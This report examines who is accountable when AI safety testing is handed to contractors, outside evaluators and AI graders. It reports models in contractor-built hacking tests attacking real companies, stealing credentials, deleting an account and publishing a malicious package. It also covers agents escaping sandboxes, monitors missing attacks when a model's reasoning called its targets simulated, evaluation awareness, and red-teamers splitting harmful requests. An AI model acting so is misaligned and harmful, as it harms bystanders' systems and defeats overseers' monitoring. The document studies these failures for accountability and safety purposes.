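# Accountability when AI safety evaluation is delegated to contractors and automated graders

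## Who does which part of an AI safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that hold. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run many of these tests before a release and report them in a system card. The card describes the tests and uses the results to support the developer's verdict on whether the model is safe enough for a stated use.

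Developers rarely do all the work behind a system card themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in the Fable version. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests, but biosecurity specialists, security contractors, academics, paid online workers and other AI models also contributed. Only Anthropic issued the verdict. When such a verdict proves wrong, any of these parties may have made the mistake, and it can be hard to establish which one did or who owes an explanation.

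A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer can find weaknesses before release. Both kinds of test need a harness, the software and computing environment in which the model runs. The harness sets how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use and whether it can reach the internet.

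The next step is to score the model's answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria. People can do this, but a large test yields thousands of answers, so developers now leave much of the scoring to an automated grader, which is another AI model. Researchers also call this "LLM-as-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Graders can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, so researchers describe them by their sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs they flag, and their specificity, the share of harmless outputs they pass.

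An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's tests. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer's premises or systems. OpenAI announced a pilot of this arrangement in November 2026, but the access looks much narrower than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluation chain is the whole sequence of people, firms and programs between a test's design and the published conclusion. A handoff is any point in the chain where one party passes instructions, access, data or results to another.

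### Responsibility, accountability, liability and assurance

People use "responsible" to mean several things, and when work is delegated, different parties can be responsible in different senses. Suppose a developer pays a firm to write prompts that ask for help with a poisoning. The firm writes clumsy prompts, the model refuses them all, and the developer releases the model. A year later, a poisoner gets real help from it.

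The firm was responsible for the prompts in the narrow sense that writing them was its task. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's work to someone who can impose consequences. The firm is accountable to the developer, which can drop it as a supplier. Who the developer is accountable to depends on its board, its customers and the law. Liability means owing damages, and a court might place it on the developer, the firm, or neither. Assurance means giving other people grounds for confidence. If the system card named the firm, readers probably took some assurance from the name, although nobody had asked the firm whether the model was safe.

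Evaluators are often careful to say how much assurance their work provides. METR, a research organisation that tests how far models can work on their own, contributed a statement to the Fable 5.1 card about the model's ability to do AI research. In a footnote, METR said that it had gathered evidence about that ability and had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was therefore responsible for its own tests and offered limited assurance, while Anthropic remained responsible for the verdict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is more cautious. It regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for such evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

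The difficulty of assigning blame in a long chain of people is older than AI. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson still wanted to judge officials individually, by what each had caused and what each knew or should have known. He objected that blaming whoever is at the top ignores subordinates who knew better, and that blaming the organisation as a whole means nobody in particular has to answer for the outcome.

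Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed, so it was hard to blame any one of them for the deaths and injuries. Nissenbaum identified three more obstacles to accountability in computing: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

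In a safety evaluation, a contractor might write prompts to the developer's specification, an automated grader might apply the developer's rubric, an analyst might average the scores, and an executive might rely on the average. If the specification left out the harm that later occurs, each person can truthfully say that they did what they were asked to do. They can also blame the automated grader.

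### How a percentage gets into a system card

The table sets out the usual steps. Developers arrange them differently, and one team may do several.

| Step | Who usually does it | What they pass on | What the receiver usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The developer's policy and risk staff | A list of harms to test for | Which harms the staff considered and dropped |
| Task writing | In-house experts, benchmark builders, paid workers | Prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule | Whether real attackers would behave this way |
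| Model access | The developer's engineers | A version of the model | Whether customers will get the same version |
| Test runs | The developer or an outside evaluator | Transcripts | Whether the harness worked as described |
| Grading | Automated graders, domain experts | A score for each transcript | Which scores are wrong, short of rereading |
| Aggregation | The developer's analysts | A percentage with an error margin | Which failures the average conceals |
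| Drafting | The developer's researchers and writers | Text and tables | What the writers left out |
| Sign-off | The developer's leadership | The verdict | How much each result counted |

According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points, and gave some help with the rest, about one request in nineteen.

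The threat model behind this score is Anthropic's own usage policy, which the test divides into 16 areas, so a harm that the policy does not cover cannot lower the score. The prompts come in seven languages, but the passage that reports the score omits how many there are and who wrote them. Anthropic refers readers to its card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for the method. It gives more detail about its longer, multi-turn tests, in which in-house policy experts write a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user.

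Cost also limits which tasks evaluators can build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. If a test is never built because it is too expensive, readers of a system card have no way to notice that it is missing.

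The 94.67% harmless rate depends heavily on which setup the evaluator can access. Anthropic measured it on the final version of the model, without the extra safeguards it applies in production and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model before a user types anything). With a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product, the harmless rate was 99.53%. The same underlying model therefore failed about eleven times as often in the first setup (5.33% versus 0.47%). Anthropic reports the two results side by side, but an outside evaluator with a login often has to rely on the developer's description of the system being tested. In Anthropic's biology and chemistry exercises, for instance, participants generally used an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness training removed, and the claim that this version is representative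 comes from Anthropic.

Evaluators sometimes don't get to test the final version of a system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with an earlier problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix, which may well be true.

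Running the tests also introduces errors. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's scores on a set of health questions because someone had misconfigured the evaluation. Handing off work makes such errors more likely. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic traced a series of incidents in its cybersecurity tests to a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular, that had left test systems connected to the live internet.

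Graders turn transcripts into numbers, and the rubric they use strongly affects the result. In one of Anthropic's test cases, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on safer injecting, which a drug charity might consider a good answer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and its graders flagged many responses for containing procedural detail even though those responses discouraged drug use. A more lenient rubric would have produced a higher percentage from the same transcripts, but readers can't tell how much higher without seeing them.

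The analysts combine results from 16 policy areas in seven languages, 112 combinations in all, into one figure. Separate tables in the card indicate how much the results vary. On the API (the programmers' interface, with no system prompt), the harmless rate was 99.90% for child safety and 95.69% for disordered eating. Illegal substances accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%.

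The writers then choose how to describe the result. Anthropic describes the gap with Opus 5 as almost two percentage points. It could also have said that Fable 5.1 failed nearly 50% more often than Opus 5 (5.33% against 3.66%). Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave rather different impressions. The summary at the front of the card gives no number, only that the model responded undesirably "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

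Outsiders learn least about sign-off. Anthropic says that outside testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but it doesn't say how much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, thinks the weighing is largely informal. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he wrote of the successor model's card that Anthropic's judgements on the most serious risks are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", though he agreed with most of them. His main objection concerned automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had given two reasons for deciding that the previous model didn't cross the threshold, one of which was that there had been no sustained doubling, and it again decided that the threshold did not apply. An outside evaluator's estimate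 can be very close to the threshold without the evaluator having any say in where the threshold is set or whether the model has crossed it.

### The participants

Developers still do most of the testing themselves, but a small industry of outside evaluators has grown up around them. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with these evaluators, though many questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

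METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 illustrates what an external evaluator does and how much it depends on the developer. METR had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran three tests: an open-ended research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a set of conceptual arguments. But it based its assessment mainly on other material. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also drew on its own knowledge of earlier models and trends, and on a source it could not disclose. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is an informed opinion from a capable evaluator, but most of the new evidence came from Anthropic. METR was open about these limits, so outsiders can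 judge how much to rely on its conclusion.

Apollo Research specialises in looking for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm. For that reason, some evaluators want to test models during training. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds software for studying how models behave and for searching large collections of transcripts. This work falls mainly under grading.

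Irregular is a commercial firm that tests models' hacking abilities. It has about 45 employees in Tel Aviv and roughly $80 million in venture capital, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In a typical test, its staff instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack and tell it that it is in a safe environment, often a sandbox (an isolated computer environment with no internet connection). The work takes days or weeks. Irregular controls much of the harness, and the developer has to trust Irregular's description of it.

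Firms that red-team safeguards work on shorter contracts. For Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and found that one was ordinary repair work that its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked innocent. Only four of the ten ended in a working attack, always with help from a second, weaker model. The review looks reasonable on Anthropic's account of it, but it means that the client decided which of the contractor's findings counted.

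Unlike contractors, government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but they too need developers to give them access. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, and Anthropic reported these tests alongside five evaluations of hacking ability. Transformer notes that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release because the companies allow it.

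The people who build a benchmark may never run it on the model being evaluated. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test of practical virology knowledge with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and helped design longer virology tasks with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, partnered with Anthropic on a test of genetic sequence design and supplied the results of 57 human participants for comparison. Model developers can also help build benchmarks. ExploitGym, a set of 869 real software vulnerabilities that models try to exploit, came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and collaborators at several other institutions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

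Anthropic engages workers through what it calls data work platforms to choose between model answers, take part in safety evaluation and try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. These workers deal with the platform, which deals with the developer, so the people who wrote the policy hear of a misunderstanding about what counts as harmful only after it has been passed on twice.

Finally, AI models do some of the grading, and a grader can be closely related to the model it grades. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program and read out a secret string, which ordinary software can verify. An AI judge then decides whether the model exploited the intended flaw or found another way in. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was always the same model as the one under test. The secret string limits the harm a lenient judge could do, since no model scores without a real break-in. The benchmark's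 judging method had also passed a comparison with cases that experts had audited. The choice of grader matters more when a test has no such mechanical check and the grader's opinion is the whole score.

### What outside testing is for

"External testing" covers very different kinds of work, which two published classifications help to sort. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's arrangements into three types.

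In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests an early version of the model with its own methods and makes its own claim about some ability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Some teams tested the model with and without its safeguards. Some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

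In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user might do. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI shared its outputs and methods with reviewers over several weeks. It changed parts of the procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

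OpenAI's remaining category of outside assessment is probing by subject-matter experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which targets particular safeguards. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish.

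The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether the results support the conclusions. Robustness work tests the same safety claims by different methods, either with an evaluator's own tests or by attacking the safeguards. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. OpenAI's methodology reviews are confirmation, its independent evaluations are robustness work, and its expert panels are mostly supplementation.

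The Forum acknowledges the limits of each approach. An assessor who repeats a test needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and rubrics, and both are hard to get. Someone who reviews only the method will miss mistakes made while running the test. Someone who reviews the developer's overall safety argument relies on documents that describe how the safeguards were designed, which may differ from how they operate. An evaluator with its own methods does not rely on the developer's assumptions, but those methods vary in quality, and results are difficult to compare without common technical standards.

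For accountability, the important distinction is between supplementation and the other kinds of outside help. The Frontier Model Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. A biologist who writes questions for a developer improves the developer's test but doesn't check its findings. Yet a system card can list both kinds of help under the same heading. In the Fable 5.1 card, SecureBio and Dyno mainly supplied tests, Trajectory Labs attacked the safeguards, and METR made its own assessment of one ability. Where Anthropic reports the 94.67% figure, it doesn't mention anyone outside the company repeating or reviewing the test.

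### How much the cards of 2026 disclose

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card names about a dozen outside organisations and gives hours worked or prompts sent for some of them. It does not name the data work platforms, and it describes their workers in a single paragraph, mostly about pay and working conditions. That paragraph has become standard text. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, has the same two headings, "Crowd workers" and "External testing", in the same places. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the opening section of the November card, where earlier cards carry this material. Credit can also be omitted by accident. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic amended it to note the Center for AI Safety's contribution to the virology test.

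Disclosure about graders is patchier and varies from test to test within one document. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states that the ExploitGym judge is the model under test. A "Claude grader" scores political even-handedness, an unspecified "LLM policy grader" sorts cybersecurity conversations, and the grader that looks for cheating in one of the hacking tests has moved to "a newer model". The passage on the harmful-request score, which is probably among the figures most useful to an ordinary reader, does not identify the grader.

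OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a similar gap. Its main measure of harmful responses is the "safe completion rate", the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies, but the description doesn't specify who or what decides whether they do. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Someone comparing cards from successive releases could therefore mistake a change of grader for a change in the model. The new card's tables also include fresh figures for a few earlier models, which are a better basis for judging whether models are getting safer. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because the test conversations are deliberately chosen from cases that earlier models handled badly.

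Even a card that explains its grader can leave readers unsure what a score means. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examine transcripts of its behavioural tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was in a test, where 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to something the model did. The share scoring 6 or more was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits Anthropic for measuring this at all, but argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common the awareness is. cheema's larger complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot work out how far to discount the rest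 of the alignment results.

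## What went wrong in the tests Anthropic ran with a contractor?

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several outside organisations during hacking tests that Anthropic thought had no connection to the internet. The contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had written the prompt, which wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

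Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format in security training. In a fictional scenario, the model has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. The test environment had internet access "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models also ran without Anthropic's production safeguards so that the company could measure what the underlying model could do. Safety therefore depended on the test environment keeping the model contained.

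### The sequence of events

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic. ElcomSoft, a forensic software company, gives the date when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its own systems. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, worked out the date of the Mythos 5 run from the public records of PyPI, a registry of Python software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
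|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's system |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first review took place |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that an unidentified AI agent had been inside its systems |
| July 18 | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI |
| July 21 | OpenAI said that the agent at Hugging Face was its own |
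| July 23 | Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic had identified three incidents, spread over six runs |
| July 27 | Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic published its first account |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, revised its explanation and announced an agreement with METR to investigate |

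The January run went unnoticed for about seven months and the earliest April run for about three. The Mythos 5 run took place five days before the review began.

### The harm to outsiders

The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from the simulated target, found the real company instead, and attacked it. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data in these runs. In September, Anthropic added that in the most aggressive run the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, retrieved their chat histories and deleted a user account. Anthropic hadn't mentioned any deletion in July.

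Fifteen outside systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. According to Hakan's reading of the registry's log, PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes. If it had stayed up longer, ordinary programmers might have installed it too.

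An internal research model searched elsewhere after its target machine shut down on a 24-hour timer. It broke into one company's systems and stopped once it recognised the company as real. The early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read personal information about one person.

The victims were not involved in the evaluations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July post had not detected the intrusions, and learned of them only because Anthropic checked.

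### Who was supposed to check the network?

Anthropic has called the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", and who is to blame depends on which it was. If there was a misunderstanding about the specification, Irregular may have thought Anthropic wanted internet access, and Anthropic's prompt was wrong. A misconfiguration would mean that both firms wanted a sealed environment and somebody set it up badly.

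Irregular's own statements fit the second reading better. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that in August the company said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access and blamed "human oversight" (meaning a slip). OpenAI, whose models were involved in a similar accident in an Irregular environment, also described the tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

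One wrong setting doesn't seem to explain all four cases. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection, Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the other two models went through machines in the exercise that were online. Three different gaps in four exercises suggest that nobody had systematically tested whether the environments were sealed.

Anthropic has not said which firm was supposed to validate the internet paths. In July, it listed that validation among several measures, on its own side and its partner's, that could have prevented the incidents. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Irregular had built that layer. Anthropic had not adequately checked Irregular's work, and it repeated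 the contractor's mistake to the model as fact.

Irregular has said less in public about its part. In July, a spokesperson told Axios for its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that the firm's investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that it had timed its account so that it and some of the other parties could finish their disclosures. It called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in tests before release. CyberScoop reports that Irregular also argues that models need such access for a full test of their hacking abilities. That may well be true, but it supports only access that everybody knows about and supervises.

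Some of the fault was clearly Anthropic's. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the exercise had become impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it attacked a stranger's machine.

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It described this as part of a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering custom of studying a failure without singling out culprits. This encourages people to report mistakes, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell who had agreed to check what. Anthropic took on the repairs without conceding that it had caused the whole failure, and said nothing about liability.

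### Why nobody noticed for months

Someone reading the full transcripts would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. But each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the published transcript of the Mythos 5 run alone fills 1,022 pages, according to Hakan. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring strengthening its internal security and, by its own account, overlooked evaluations in that work, "third-party evaluations above all".

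A larger sample might not have been enough. Anthropic later ran one of its existing monitors, an AI model, over the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

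Anthropic first used AI agents to search the 141,006 runs quickly for incidents, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet started. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring, but it again relies on a model's reading of transcripts that hardly any person will ever see.

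### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means a model behaves as its developer intends. The models had been told that nothing they could reach was real, so they had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of the game. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own.

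By the end of August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9 it named the alignment problems as "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written.

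Several experiments led to this change. Researchers showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it was seeing as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Changing the model's stated belief barely changed what it did, which is harder to reconcile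 with the July account than anything the model wrote.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned at various points in the attack, it usually said that the company was real (89% of the time) and that it had permission (75%). When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. When researchers added a notice forbidding access to the site's output, the share of replays in which the model did anything to the site fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction in the prompt reduced it to zero. None of the original prompts had said which systems were in scope. A one-sentence instruction from Anthropic would probably have prevented the worst of the four incidents, even with Irregular's network unrestricted.

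The research model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging than it did in July, because in replays from the same moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These results come from Anthropic's own staff, who relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers and could not check every classification by hand. They consider the comparisons between conditions more reliable than the absolute rates. They also looked inside the models for signs of unspoken doubt and found what they describe as weak evidence. The fourth incident has had only a limited assessment. Still, a developer has little to gain from finding that its own model behaved worse than it first said, so this finding is easier to believe.

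Who is to blame depends on the account. Under the July account, the people at both firms who configured the network or should have checked it have questions to answer. The misaligned behaviour in the September account is a matter for Anthropic alone, because Irregular had no hand in training the models. Nissenbaum warned that people escape accountability by blaming the computer, and the September account could have been used that way. But Anthropic went on to examine how it had made the model. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the version trained without the exercises, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, although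 it has not found a single root cause.

The September account does not clear Irregular either, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a sealed environment. But a separate test suggests that the false statement in the prompt was not necessary for the bad behaviour. In July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation, and the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic later judged this behaviour severe (Arghire 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

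### The incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident involved no comparable handoff. OpenAI was running an internal benchmark in its own isolated environment, with the model's usual refusals switched off, and its agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents that used a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate a hack lasting several days. "Escape" is a fair word for that. In the Anthropic cases, the way out was already open, as Axios corrected its story to make clear, so the word is misleading there and makes the model sound like the only culprit.

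Responsibility for the Hugging Face incident is easier to assign because no contractor was involved, but OpenAI's own monitoring did no better at exposing it. The incident came to light because the victim found it first, as the commentator in Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* noted.

OpenAI also had an incident in an environment that Irregular built. Again, a fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real website. The incident as described is so similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident that the two companies may have been using the same exercise.

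Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, discussed the firm's role in the circumstances behind the incidents at all four developers in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). That role does not necessarily mean Irregular built the environments for the Meta and Google tests, so its part in those cases is less certain than in the others.

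When several developers hire the same specialist for independent testing, one mistake can affect them all, so prompt warnings between firms matter more. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday, July 24, and told Irregular the following Monday. Irregular, which Globes reports also worked for OpenAI and Google, presumably could not warn its other clients before then.

### Remedies and METR's investigation

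Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. The rules apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong. Anthropic now expects partners to:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to break out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision;
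- confirm that the exercise is solvable;
- state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of scope.

Some evidence suggests that such changes would help. When researchers replayed the research model's run and let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Under the rules, the partner is still responsible for much of the checking, and Anthropic has not said how it will confirm that a partner has done this work.

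The models have improved, but they still need containment. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic cautions that the simulation actively provokes bad behaviour and that the models correctly suspected it was fake. The company reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

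METR's investigation should provide the first detailed outside account of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. If work began when Anthropic announced it, that period ended in early November. METR had probably not published a report on the incidents by November 23, since its public list of updates contained none. The list is incomplete, though, as it omits the August investigation of OpenAI in which two METR staff took part.

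According to The Decoder, METR argued after the Hugging Face incident that a thorough investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. Anthropic has published a good deal on those questions, but much less about what its staff and Irregular's staff told each other about the network. In describing METR's access, Anthropic mentions its own transcripts and employees but not Irregular's.

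## What changes when red-teaming is done by hired outsiders?

Irregular supplied test environments in which models attacked computers. Developers also pay people to attack the models themselves. A red-teamer has to imagine a harm, write requests that might produce it, and decide whether the model's answers are bad enough to report. Some hired red-teamers are professors and others do piecework, and two or three companies may stand between them and the staff who wrote the developer's safety policy.

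Much of the evidence about this work comes from interviews. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews, many from 2023, and on observation of three public events. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, only two of whom worked for outsourcing firms. Both samples are small and may not be typical, but the interviewees spoke more frankly than companies usually do in system cards.

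### How developers buy red-teaming

Companies can contract experts individually, but this becomes very expensive on a large scale. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, announced in September 2023, consists of outside specialists in AI and many other fields. An academic hired by several companies told Singh and colleagues that the arrangement mostly benefited both sides. She added that she did not depend on the money, and that temporary work without benefits is different for people who do.

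Specialist firms sell complete red-teaming exercises, such as Trajectory Labs' attacks on Fable 5.1. Data-labour companies recruit large numbers of people to write and label training data, and some, including Scale AI, also sell red-teaming. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's approach: agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, letting the model write and run code as an attacker would, and having security experts judge whether the result is dangerous.

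Agencies can add another layer between a developer and its contractors. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and check whether they use AI tools to do their work. Several people who reviewed prompts and helped train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using such tools. This was training work, but red-teaming has the same weakness, because a developer that pays people to devise attacks may get attacks written by a chatbot.

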